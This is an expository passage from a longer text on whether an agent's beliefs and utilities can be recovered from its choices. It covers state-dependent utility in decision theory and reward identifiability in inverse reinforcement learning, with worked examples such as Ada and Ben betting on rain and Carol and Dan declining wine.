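Let μ(*s*) be an agent's probability for state *s*, and let *u*ₛ be its utility function in that state. A bet *f* that pays *f*(*s*) in state *s* is worth

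sum over states *s* of μ(*s*) × *u*ₛ(*f*(*s*))

Now take any other belief μ̃ that gives each of these states a positive probability, and multiply the utility function in each state by μ(*s*)/μ̃(*s*). With the new belief and the new utilities, the bet is worth

sum over *s* of μ̃(*s*) × [μ(*s*)/μ̃(*s*)] × *u*ₛ(*f*(*s*)) = sum over *s* of μ(*s*) × *u*ₛ(*f*(*s*))

The new belief cancels, so every bet keeps its value. The two utility–belief pairs therefore predict the same choices among all bets on these states, and this holds for any μ̃.

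Suppose Ada thinks the chance of rain is 0.8, and a pound is worth 1 to her in any weather. Ben thinks the chance is 0.5, but he has more use for money when it rains, perhaps because he then needs taxis. A pound is worth 1.6 to him in rain and 0.4 in dry weather. A bet that pays £*x* if it rains and £*y* if it doesn't is worth

Ada: 0.8 × *x* + 0.2 × *y*

Ben: 0.5 × 1.6*x* + 0.5 × 0.4*y* = 0.8*x* + 0.2*y*

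Like Ada, Ben satisfies Savage's axioms, and every method described so far assigns him a probability of 0.8 for rain. With Anscombe and Aumann's roulette ticket, for example, £100 if it rains is worth 80 to Ben, and a ticket that wins £100 with chance *p* whatever the weather is worth 100*p*, so he is indifferent between them at *p* = 0.8.

Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't help either. The most popular scheme, the quadratic scoring rule, pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. *Belief identification by proxy* works out what a forecaster in Ben's position will report when utility is proportional to money:

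reported odds = true odds × (worth of money if it happens / worth of money if it doesn't)

Ben thinks the odds of rain are 1 to 1, but money is worth four times as much to him if it rains as if it doesn't. He therefore reports odds of 4 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.8.

Ramsey's coin is open to the same doubt. Baccelli (2019) illustrates this in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* with an event that changes the exchange rate between two currencies. Suppose a dollar will buy one euro if the government wins an election and two euros if the opposition wins. A voter is indifferent between a bet that pays €100 if the government wins and one that pays €100 if the opposition wins, so an observer who pays in euros concludes that the voter thinks the two equally likely. But €100 will be worth $100 if the government wins and only $50 if the opposition wins, so the voter is also indifferent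 between bets that pay those dollar amounts. An observer who pays in dollars therefore concludes that the voter gives the government a 1/3 chance. Each observer has assumed that the currency they pay in is worth the same to the voter whoever wins, and more bets won't show which of them is right.

### Why news does not separate them

Ada and Ben start from different beliefs, so they might react differently to evidence. Suppose both know that the weather service forecasts a dry day before 10% of wet days and 80% of dry ones. They now hear a dry forecast.

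| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain before the forecast | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability of rain after it | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Value of £*x* if wet, £*y* if dry | (*x* + 2*y*)/3 | (1.6*x* + 3.2*y*)/9 |

Ben's value is 8/15 of Ada's for every *x* and *y*. The same fraction applies to cash in hand, so they still rank all bets alike and pay the same prices. Both apply Bayes' rule with the same likelihoods, so the factors that made Ben equivalent to Ada before the forecast still do so after it, up to a change of unit.

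Bets on the forecast don't separate belief from utility either. Ada gives a dry forecast a probability of 0.24 and Ben gives it 0.45, but each will pay only 24p for a bet that returns £1 if the forecast is dry. Ben won't pay more because a dry forecast usually comes before a dry day, when he has little use for money.

Ada and Ben bet differently when they adopt new beliefs instead of updating their old ones. If both move to a town where they know it rains on half of all days, Ada will pay 50p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains, and Ben will still pay 80p. In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind built a method on this difference, in which the observer stipulates the probabilities and asks the agent which bets it would then prefer. The agent has to say what it would choose if it held beliefs it doesn't hold, so its choices are hypothetical.

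### Aumann's letter to Savage

In *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, Aumann (1987) describes a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man thinks she has an even chance of surviving. Given a choice between a bet that pays $100 if she survives and one that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, he would choose the first, because the money would mean little to him without her. An observer using Savage's method would wrongly conclude that he thinks she will probably survive.

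Treating "$100 with her" and "$100 without her" as different prizes creates another problem. Savage's acts can assign any prize to any state, so the husband would need preferences about having his wife with him in the state in which she has died. A later theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker avoids such combinations. Savage replied to Aumann that the problem was serious, but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

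An observer who only wants to predict Ben's bets can ignore this problem, because crediting him with a probability of 0.8 predicts all of them correctly, whether or not he holds that belief. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes an early view among theorists that the problem therefore doesn't matter, and replies that people often want to know beliefs for other reasons. An investor who asks a property expert about house prices wants to know what the expert thinks will happen, not how the expert would bet. A political scientist may find that voters bet heavily on their own candidate, but this could be because they are overconfident or because they expect to have more use for money if their candidate wins.

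An error in measuring an agent's beliefs also causes an error in the utility inferred from its choices. In 2008 Adeline Delavande used women's choices of contraceptive and their own estimates of the probability of pregnancy to infer how much they minded the possible outcomes and predict how they would respond to new policies. Such predictions require measuring the women's beliefs accurately, but paying them for accurate forecasts could distort their answers, because they have a stake in whether they become pregnant.

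### Agents who can influence the outcome

The economist Jacques Drèze saw in 1961 that an agent reveals more when it can influence the event it is betting on. Baccelli's example is a manager who bets on whether a colleague's employee will be promoted. She can lobby the colleague to bring the chance of promotion to any value between 1/4 and 3/4. The observer sees her bets but not her lobbying. If a bet is worth more to her when the employee is promoted, she will lobby for the promotion and value the bet as if promotion had a 3/4 chance. She will lobby against the promotion and use a 1/4 chance instead if the bet is worth more to her when the employee is not promoted.

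Any rescaling now has to work for both probabilities at once. Let *k*₁ and *k*₂ be the factors by which it multiplies the probabilities of promotion and no promotion. The new probabilities must add up to 1 in each case:

(3/4) × *k*₁ + (1/4) × *k*₂ = 1

(1/4) × *k*₁ + (3/4) × *k*₂ = 1

The only solution is *k*₁ = *k*₂ = 1, which changes nothing, so the observer can identify her beliefs from the bets. Ada can't influence the weather, so the observer gets only the equation 0.8*k*₁ + 0.2*k*₂ = 1 from her. It has many solutions, including *k*₁ = 0.625 and *k*₂ = 2.5, which turn Ada's description into Ben's.

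With more states, the agent must be able to bring about as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states. Drèze and Aldo Rustichini described this as being able to influence the probability of every state, but Baccelli shows that such influence isn't always enough. Suppose there are three states, and the first and third are equally likely whatever the agent does. If each has probability *p*, we can replace those probabilities with *p*/2 and 3*p*/2, and multiply the utilities in the two states by 2 and 2/3. The probabilities still add up to 1, and every bet keeps its value.

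The approach also assumes that lobbying itself doesn't make the manager worse off. Karni's theory allows some ways of lobbying to burden her more than others, but the observer must then see what she does. Even when the method fully succeeds, it identifies only how likely she thinks the promotion is given each way of lobbying, and none of those beliefs need match what she would expect if she kept quiet. Drèze acknowledged that the method doesn't work for events the agent can't affect, such as the weather.

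Baccelli's paper on state-dependent utility points out that the same equations can apply to agents with no influence. A cautious agent may think the chance of rain is between 1/4 and 3/4 and value each bet using whichever of those two probabilities is worse for that bet. Different bets then involve different probabilities, as they did for the manager. So the problem is worst for an agent that has a single, definite probability and maximises expected utility. The cautious agent's range is hard to interpret, however, because it may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as a belief. Both arguments also assume that a prize's utility in a given state doesn't depend on which bet paid it.

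### Choice frequencies and very large prizes

*Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows how to infer an agent's beliefs and state-dependent utilities from the way its choices vary when it has information the observer can't see. If the observer knows how the agent's signals relate to the states, choice frequencies in one setting identify both. Otherwise, the observer needs two settings, one strictly more informative than the other.

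For example, Ada and Ben each hear the weather forecast in private every morning and then choose between betting £1 on rain and £1 on dry weather. Both bet on dry weather when the forecast is dry, and on rain otherwise. The observer knows that the forecast is dry on 10% of rainy days and 80% of dry days. A person who bets on dry weather on 24% of days therefore seems to have a prior probability of rain of 0.8, because 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24%. A person who does so on 45% of days seems to have a prior of 0.5.

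But the weather, not Ben's beliefs, determines how often each forecast comes. If it rains on 80% of days, Ben will bet on dry weather on 24% of days, and the observer will infer that he has a prior of 0.8. The calculation recovers his belief only if it matches the actual frequency of rain. The calculation also needs many independent repetitions, and *Belief identification by proxy* objects that this rules out one-off events such as a presidential election.

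Karni proposed a mechanism in 1999 that works with one-off events. It assumes that utility is bounded in every state, and its estimate approaches the agent's true belief as the stakes grow without limit, so an experimenter would have to offer enormous prizes or settle for hypothetical ones. Also in 1999, Jean-Yves Jaffray and Karni dealt with the special case where money is worth more in one state only because the agent has another payment that depends on the state, such as an existing insurance policy. They first measure this hidden payment and then correct for it. This doesn't help with Aumann's husband, whose preferences don't depend on hidden payments.

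### A question in which the agent has no stake

*Belief identification by proxy* starts from a variant of Aumann's example. A man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, then P(paralysed) × 90,000 = P(recovers) × 10,000, so she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she may have little use for money if he doesn't recover.

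Instead of betting with her on his recovery, the observer bets with her on a related question, which the paper calls a proxy. Her husband is about to enter a trial of a new drug without knowing it, and she knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. The observer asks her two questions:

- If he recovers, how likely is it that he had the drug?
- If he stays paralysed, how likely is it that he had the drug?

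The observer pays her for accuracy on the question that turns out to apply. Each payment scheme operates within a single state of her husband's health, so the worth of money is the same throughout it and the usual methods give her true answer. Suppose she says 0.80 and 0.40. Her probability of recovery when she doesn't know which treatment he had, *r*, must then satisfy

0.80 × *r* + 0.40 × (1 − *r*) = 0.50

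so *r* = 0.25. Multiplying out gives her probability for each combination:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The placebo does nothing, so she thinks he is as likely to recover without the trial as with the placebo. That probability is 0.05/0.50, or 10%, where her insurance choice had suggested 90%. Combining this belief with her insurance choice also identifies her utilities, and a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

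The method requires four conditions. The most important is the exclusion condition that, once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care whether he had the drug. Second, her belief given some event about the proxy, here that he had the placebo, must equal the belief the observer wants to measure. Third, she must accept the announced 50%. Fourth, her answers to the two questions must differ or, with more than two states, her conditional distributions must be linearly independent.

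A proxy is more useful than ordinary news because its probability is announced. Suppose Ada and Ben each receive a slip of paper that reads "dry". They know that half of these slips carry a real forecast, with the same 10% and 80% rates as before, and that the other half are filler. Ada will pay 50p for a bet that returns £1 if her slip is real. Ben also knows that the chance is one half, but he will pay only 35p, because a real slip makes dry weather more likely and money is worth less to him in dry weather. The observer can tell from the gap between 35p and 50p that the weather affects what money is worth to Ben.

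| Method | What the observer needs to see | What the observer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Stipulated probabilities | Hypothetical choices | The agent can choose as if it held a belief it doesn't hold |
| Drèze | Bets by an agent that can influence the states | Enough independent ways to influence them, at no cost to the agent |
| Lu | Many repeated choices, with varying information | The agent's prior matches the frequencies of its signals |
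| Karni's mechanism of 1999 | Choices with extremely large prizes | Utility has limits in every state |
| Jaffray and Karni's correction | Choices that reveal the hidden payments | The state matters only through those payments |
| *Belief identification by proxy* | One set of conditional bets for each state | The agent has no stake in the proxy once it knows the state, and accepts the announced probability |

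### How a bad proxy would show

The wife's answers can reveal some bad proxies. If she answers 0.50 to both questions, every value of *r* fits, so the proxy is useless. If she answers 0.80 and 0.60, no value of *r* between 0 and 1 can produce the announced 0.50, because an average of the two answers can't be lower than both. She may not have believed the announcement, or she may care about the drug for its own sake.

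The observer can also test the exclusion condition by checking how she ranks prizes. Suppose she would rather win a walking holiday than a year of home help if her husband recovers after taking the placebo, but not if he recovers after taking the drug. She evidently expects the drug to have after-effects. A second proxy provides another check. *Belief identification by proxy* suggests a gene that half of all men carry, which is linked to recovery but has no other consequences. If the observer infers a 10% chance of recovery from the trial and 30% from the gene, at least one of the two proxies is bad.

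A proxy can pass all these tests and still be wrong. Suppose the wife expects the drug to leave a recovered man slightly unwell, so that a dollar is worth half as much to her after a recovery with the drug as after one with the placebo. Under the scoring rule, she then reports odds of 2 to 1 that he had the drug, given recovery, although her true odds are 4 to 1. Her answers are now 0.67 and 0.40. The announced 0.50 lies between them, and she still prefers more money to less in every case. But the calculation gives *r* = 0.375 and a chance of recovery of 25% instead of 10%.

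Behaviour can therefore show that a proxy is bad, but not that it is good. Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate an effect with instrumental variables, because they have to assume that an outside factor affects the outcome through only one channel. In both cases the observer must make an assumption that the data can't confirm, but can choose a setting where it is easy to believe. For example, it is far more plausible that a wife doesn't care which pill her husband took, once she knows how he is, than that she has no stake in his recovery.

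### What a preference for information reveals

An observer can also learn about an agent's utility from the information the agent wants. In *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, Whitmeyer (2024) considers an observer who knows the agent's prior but not its utility function, and sees how the agent ranks different signals.

In the umbrella example, the utilities were 10 for a dry walk without the umbrella, 7 for any walk with it and 0 for a wet walk without it, so the walker takes the umbrella when the probability of rain is above 0.3. The walker's prior probability of rain is 0.2. A forecast that moves it to either 0.1 or 0.3 has no value because it can't improve the walker's decision. A forecast that moves it to either 0 or 0.4, equally often, raises expected utility from 8 to 8.5. The observer can compare forecasts like these to find where they start to have value, and so learn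 that the walker changes plan at 0.3.

At that threshold the umbrella's expected benefit equals its expected cost, so its benefit in rain must be 7/3 of its cost in dry weather. Rankings alone can't determine the unit of utility, but if the observer also knows that the more useful forecast is worth 0.5, the benefit must be 7 and the cost 3.

Whitmeyer proves that this works for any finite number of states, as long as only finitely many actions are ever worth taking. A finite list of rankings identifies those actions, apart from their names, and the beliefs at which each is best. An indifference shows that the best action stays the same across a range of beliefs, and a strict preference shows that it changes at a boundary. A finite number of utility differences then identifies the utility function, except for an amount that depends only on the state. For example, the walker's choice of forecasts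 won't reveal a like or dislike of rain that is the same with or without an umbrella. Reward functions in sequential problems allow more ambiguities of this kind.

An observer who doesn't know the prior can still work out from the data what every signal is worth to the agent, but again can't separate belief from utility. The walker takes the umbrella once the evidence favours rain by more than 12 to 7, the ratio that raises a probability of 0.2 to 0.3. Someone else might have a prior of 0.5, and gain 2.8 from the umbrella in rain but lose 4.8 in dry weather. This person would need evidence of the same strength and would gain the same 0.5 from the more useful forecast. An observer who knows that the walker's prior is 0.2 can rule out this second case and calculate how much the walker minds getting wet.

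## Recovering utility when the beliefs are known

An observer who knows an agent's beliefs only has to infer its utility. In sequential problems, observers seldom measure beliefs. They usually assume rational expectations and use the true transition probabilities as the agent's world model.

Two fields infer reward functions on this basis. Dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics, grew out of work such as John Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company replaces its engines. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, in 2000. According to Rawat and Rust, its largest published application is in Google Maps. Researchers there used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The two fields developed separately, but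 *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that their standard models are the same.

### Why the agent has to make mistakes

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) start with an observer who records an agent's actions and the states they lead to. The observer estimates the agent's policy from how often it takes each action in each state, and the transition probabilities from how often each action in each state leads to each next state. With a long enough record, the observer knows both and has only to recover the reward function. This also requires the discount factor β, for which the observer usually assumes a value.

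An agent that always takes the best action reveals little about its rewards. A reward function that gives the same amount for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. A function that rewards whatever the agent does also fits. Both fields therefore assume that the agent sometimes takes a worse action, and does so less often when it would lose more. How often it chooses each action then shows how strong its preferences are.

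Economists explain the variation by passing influences that only the agent can see, such as its mood that day. Each action's value gets a random boost or penalty, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Computer scientists more often assume that the agent gets a bonus for varying its choices. The bonus leads more quickly to a formula. Write *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the value of taking action *a* in state *s*:

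*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β × expected V(next state)

In each state, the agent picks its probabilities π(*a*) to maximise

sum over actions *a* of π(*a*) × [*Q*(*s*, *a*) − σ log π(*a*)]

where σ sets the size of the bonus. Moving a sliver of probability from *a* to *b* changes this total at the rate

[*Q*(*s*, *b*) − σ log π(*b*)] − [*Q*(*s*, *a*) − σ log π(*a*)]

At the best mix this rate is zero for every pair of actions, so *Q*(*s*, *a*) − σ log π(*a*) is the same for all of them. The total is a weighted average of these equal numbers, so their common value is V(*s*), the value of the state. Rearranging gives

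π(*a*) = exp([*Q*(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)] / σ)

The probabilities must add up to 1, which makes this the same as

π(*a*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/σ) / sum over actions *b* of exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)/σ)

This is the softmax policy. Kang shows that random boosts produce exactly the same probabilities if they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve used to model extreme values. So nobody can tell from any record of behaviour which of the two explanations is right.

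Doubling σ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so the observer can set σ to 1 and measure utility in the resulting unit. Taking logarithms then gives

log π(*a*) − log π(*b*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *b*)

If an agent takes *a* four times as often as *b*, the value of *a* is higher by log 4, or about 1.4. This comparison works only between actions in the same state. It also doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the actions' immediate rewards and how much from what they lead to.

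### Potential shaping

With σ = 1, the softmax formula and the definition of *Q* combine into an expression for the reward:

*r*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a*) + V(*s*) − β × expected V(next state)

Cao and colleagues prove that for any function of the state the observer chooses as V, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy. The policy therefore gives no information about V. Even when the world model and discount factor are known, the policy gives one fewer independent number in each state than there are rewards to find, because the action probabilities must add up to 1.

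Now let *r* be the true reward function and V the true value, and replace V with V − *h*, where *h* is any function of the state. The result is

*r*ₕ(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β × expected *h*(next state) − *h*(*s*)

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell studied changes of this kind, called potential shaping, in 1999. The function *h* is the potential. When the agent enters a state, its reward rises by β*h* at that state. When it leaves one step later, its reward falls by *h* at the same state, which discounting reduces to β*h*. The two terms cancel, so along any path the rewards add up to the same total as before, minus *h* at the starting state. The agent can't change where it started, so it has no reason to act differently. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that, for a fixed world model and discount factor, this is the only ambiguity that remains when choices are noisy.

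### Two guests who decline the wine

At dinner (*s*), a guest can drink juice (*a*) or wine (*b*). Juice leads to a clear head the next morning (*x*), and wine leads to a hangover (*y*). The story ends after that morning, and β = 0.9. Carol gets a little pleasure from juice and none from wine, and hangovers don't bother her. Dan loves wine and dreads the hangover.

| | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|
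| Reward for drinking juice | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for drinking wine | 0 | 9 |
| Reward for a morning with a clear head | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for a morning with a hangover | 0 | −10 |
| Total value of juice | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
| Total value of wine | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 |

Dan's reward function is Carol's after potential shaping with *h*(*y*) = 10 and *h* = 0 everywhere else. The shaping raises the reward for wine by 0.9 × 10 = 9 and lowers the reward for the hangover by 10. Juice is better than wine by 1 for both guests, so by the softmax formula each drinks juice on 73% of evenings, and a host who watched them for years couldn't tell them apart.

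Then the host starts serving alcohol-free wine and tells the guests so. Action *b* now leads to *x* instead of *y*. For Carol, juice is still worth 1 and wine 0, so she keeps choosing wine on 27% of evenings. For Dan, wine is now worth 9, and he chooses it 99.97% of the time. If the host had attributed Dan's reward function to Carol, that function would have fitted every past dinner but led to a badly wrong forecast for the next one.

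Attaching Dan's 9 to wine followed by a hangover, rather than to wine alone, doesn't solve the problem. Ng and his co-authors let the reward depend on the next state, and adding a potential in that form preserves the best policy whatever the transition probabilities are. Under that version of the shaped reward, wine followed by a clear head would earn 0, as it does for Carol. But the host has never seen wine followed by a clear head. Skalse and colleagues point out that the reward for a transition that can't happen could be anything without affecting behaviour, so the host can't infer that 0 from past dinners.

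### Anchor actions

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state, which they call the anchor. Kang sets out the proof that this is enough. The softmax formula at the anchor gives

V(*s*) = *r*(*s*, anchor) − log π(anchor) + β × expected V(next state after the anchor)

V is now the only unknown, and because β is less than 1, the equation has exactly one solution. The observer can then use V and the log ratios to calculate *Q* for every other action, and subtract the discounted value of the next state to get that action's reward.

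Suppose the host assumes that juice is worth 1 and that both kinds of morning are worth 0. These anchors are correct for Carol, and the calculation gives her the right reward for wine, 0. The same anchors also give Dan a reward of 0 for wine, but his true reward is 9. The calculated rewards fit Dan's past choices perfectly, yet they lead the host to wrongly expect that he won't choose the alcohol-free wine.

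Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust say that the assumption is "far from innocuous". They have different uses in mind. Any policy is compatible with any anchor, so a false anchor does no harm to an observer who wants to describe behaviour or predict it under the same transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust are thinking of predictions for changed conditions, which a false anchor can make badly wrong. An anchor is also more than a choice of zero and unit, because it fixes a separate number in every state.

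Replacement is the obvious anchor for the owner of the ageing car, since the price of a new car is easy to look up. But dealers pay less in part exchange for a car with more miles on it, so the net price depends on the mileage. An observer who assumes the same net price at every mileage will infer running costs that include the car's fall in resale value. Those costs will fit the owner's past decisions, but they will be wrong for a car that ages at a different speed.

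Some settings offer a more believable anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers can quit at any point, and the researchers set the reward for quitting to zero. This is reasonable if the value to readers of what they do instead doesn't depend on which episode they stop at.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer may instead assume that the agent's reward depends only on its state, not on its action. A potential *h* can then go undetected only if the expected *h* of the next state is the same for every action, because otherwise the shaped reward would depend on the action. If only constant potentials meet this condition, behaviour identifies the reward function up to an added constant. In effect, the agent's actions must have enough influence over which state comes next.

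The dinner only partly meets this condition. If the drinks themselves don't matter, a guest who drinks juice 73% of the time must prefer a clear head to a hangover by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The host can't learn how much the guest likes being at dinner, because none of the guest's actions affect that. If the drinks themselves don't matter, the guest should also choose alcohol-free wine half the time, because both drinks lead to the same morning. Depending on the assumption, the same record supports a forecast of 27%, 50% or nearly 100%.

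In 2018 Justin Fu and colleagues published adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that trains neural networks to split what they learn into a reward and a potential. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which two legs of a simulated four-legged ant stopped working. An ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, but the reward from the new method allowed the ant to learn to crawl. Kang shows that the split is guaranteed to be correct only if the reward depends only on the state, actions have deterministic effects, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity can return.

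### A second environment

Serving the alcohol-free wine is itself a way to tell Carol from Dan. With ordinary wine, the log ratio of juice to wine combines taste and consequences:

[*r*(juice) − *r*(wine)] + 0.9 × [V(clear head) − V(hangover)] = 1

With alcohol-free wine, both drinks have the same consequence, so the log ratio is *r*(juice) − *r*(wine), which is 1 for Carol and −8 for Dan. Dan's earlier log ratio was 1, so the second term was 1 − (−8) = 9, and a hangover must be 10 worse than a clear head.

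Cao and colleagues prove more generally that an agent's policies in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identify its reward function up to a constant. An environment here means the states, actions and transition probabilities, without the rewards. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments are too similar when the observer can shape the reward with one potential in the first and a different potential in the second, and get the same shaped reward in both.

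That condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. Each environment gives an expression for the same reward, so the two must be equal:

log π₁(*a*) + V₁(*s*) − β × expected₁ V₁(next state) = log π₂(*a*) + V₂(*s*) − β × expected₂ V₂(next state)

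There is one such equation for every pair of state and action, and two unknown values for every state. The equations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of their matrix, which is the number of independent equations, is one less than twice the number of states. This leaves a single number free. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and five actions, and found the required rank of 35 in all 100 trials. They also recovered the reward in a grid of 100 squares from two environments that differed only modestly, with a fifth of moves going to a random neighbouring square in one and two fifths in the other.

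Real observers have to estimate the transition probabilities, and a small error can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a margin by which the estimated equations must pass the test before the observer can trust the result.

The two policies can come from different agents who share a reward function, and even from the same environment if the agents differ in patience. A friend with Dan's tastes but a discount factor of 0.5 would give the hangover only half its weight, so wine would be worth 9 − 5 = 4 and the friend would drink it on 95% of evenings. A friend with Carol's tastes and the same impatience would still choose wine only 27% of the time. The assumption of shared tastes is the weak point, since a friend who drinks more wine may simply like it more. Rolland and colleagues suggest that an observer could instead follow one agent through an environment that changes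 over time.

Some rewards can't be identified however many environments the observer tries. If the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather, behaviour can't reveal how much the agent enjoys sunshine for its own sake. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, even if the weather follows a different pattern in each environment. In their finance example, a simulated firm decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts randomly. With 400 states, the equations needed a rank of 799 to identify the reward, but two versions of the environment gave only 552. The equations did identify the reward once they assumed it was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment. Some predictions don't depend on resolving this kind of ambiguity, because a liking for sunshine has no effect on what the agent does about anything else.

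### Letting the experimenter choose

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how much an observer could learn about an agent's reward by designing the environments it acts in. They distinguish representational ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, from experimental ambiguity, which a better environment can remove. Representational ambiguity covers the zero and unit of the reward, and the possibility that the agent is indifferent to everything and acts as it does by chance. Experimental ambiguity arises because a given environment never forces the agent to choose between certain things.

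The agent always acts optimally, and its reward depends only on the state. If the experimenter can freely set the transition probabilities, the method has two stages. In the first, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in one or move to the other. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar series of experiments finds the worst. In the second stage, the agent chooses between staying in an intermediate state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, just as a decision theorist uses a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam to measure the utility of Bangkok.

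The experimenter can do this for all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. About 20 experiments are enough to measure the utilities of 100 states to within a hundredth of the distance from worst to best. Nobody can rearrange the world this freely, so Amin and Singh also considered an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like square *y* and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. The experimenter can find out whether *y* matters to the agent, and how much, by building walls that make *x* a long walk and leave *y* nearby.

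In their simulations, one square of a ten-by-ten grid was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried standard methods on 100 different mazes, one at a time, with a range of settings. Even with the best combination of method and settings, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, too much to rank the squares reliably.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a more practical case, in which the observer picks from a fixed list of environments and each demonstration is expensive. Their method first goes through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the environment whose demonstrations should add most to what the observer knows. They assume the agent follows a softmax policy with a known σ and that its reward is a weighted sum of known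 features.

Under these assumptions, the loss from acting on the inferred reward in each listed environment shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. An environment outside the list may depend on a part of the reward that no listed environment reveals, and removing the resulting error requires a better list rather than more demonstrations.

In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. This version often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The agent then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach. The advantage depends on how much the environments differ. When Villin and colleagues used ten environments that all revealed the same information, careful selection did not help.

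### When the agent's beliefs were wrong

All of these methods assume that the agent knows its environment. Suppose the host offers Dan alcohol-free wine without telling him. Dan still expects wine to give him a hangover, so he still chooses juice 73% of the time. The host knows that both drinks lead to a clear head and assumes that Dan knows it too. The host therefore attributes Dan's choices to taste alone and infers that he values juice 1 more than wine. If juice is worth 1, the host concludes that wine is worth 0, when it is worth 9 to Dan.

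The formula for the reward shows what went wrong. It holds when the expectation uses the agent's own beliefs, but the observer uses the true probabilities. If V is the value function that the agent has in mind, then, apart from potential shaping,

inferred reward = true reward + β × (V the agent expects next − V it would expect if it knew the truth)

For Dan and the wine, this is 9 + 0.9 × (−10 − 0) = 0. The observer has mistaken a false belief about an action's consequences for a taste for or against the action itself. The agent will seem to dislike actions whose consequences it wrongly fears and to enjoy actions from which it expects too much. This is also why the shopkeeper who wrongly thought the town was poor seemed not to care about money.

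Choosing a different potential can't repair the host's mistake. Both drinks really lead to the same state, so potential shaping changes their rewards by the same amount and leaves the false preference for juice in place. The inferred reward reproduces Dan's choices exactly, so the fit doesn't reveal the mistake. It becomes visible when Dan reads the label and switches to wine, because the host predicted no change.

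*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, for nearly all the usual models of behaviour, an observer who assumes the wrong transition probabilities or discount factor can't be sure of inferring a reward with the right optimal policies. It suggests that small errors in these assumptions would presumably have small effects. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, and concludes that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the reward. These can be errors about the agent's decision rule or about its beliefs.

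The formula suggests why the rewards of patient agents are especially hard to infer. Suppose β = 0.99 and one state gives 1 more reward than another at every step forever, so that their values differ by 100. If the agent overestimates an action's chance of leading to the better state by one percentage point, the observer will overestimate the action's reward by 0.99 × 0.01 × 100, or about 1, which is roughly the whole per-step difference in reward between the two states.

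A second environment doesn't help if the agent hasn't noticed the change. Its policy is then the same in both, so the logarithms in Rolland and colleagues' equations cancel, and setting V₁ and V₂ to any shared constant solves them all. If the environments pass the rank test, these are the only solutions. The inferred reward for each action is then the logarithm of how often the agent takes it, plus a constant. With no sign of a problem in the data, the observer will conclude that the agent takes every action for its own sake, regardless of consequences.

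Other false beliefs may be detectable. The grid of 100 squares with four moves has 400 equations for 200 unknown values, so a mistaken agent's policies may not fit any reward function. The observer would then know that some assumption is false, but not whether it concerns the agent's beliefs, its decision rule or the stability of its tastes. It is safer to make the assumption about beliefs true before collecting the data, for example by showing Dan the label and letting him try the wine for a few weeks.

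## Recovering beliefs when the utility is known

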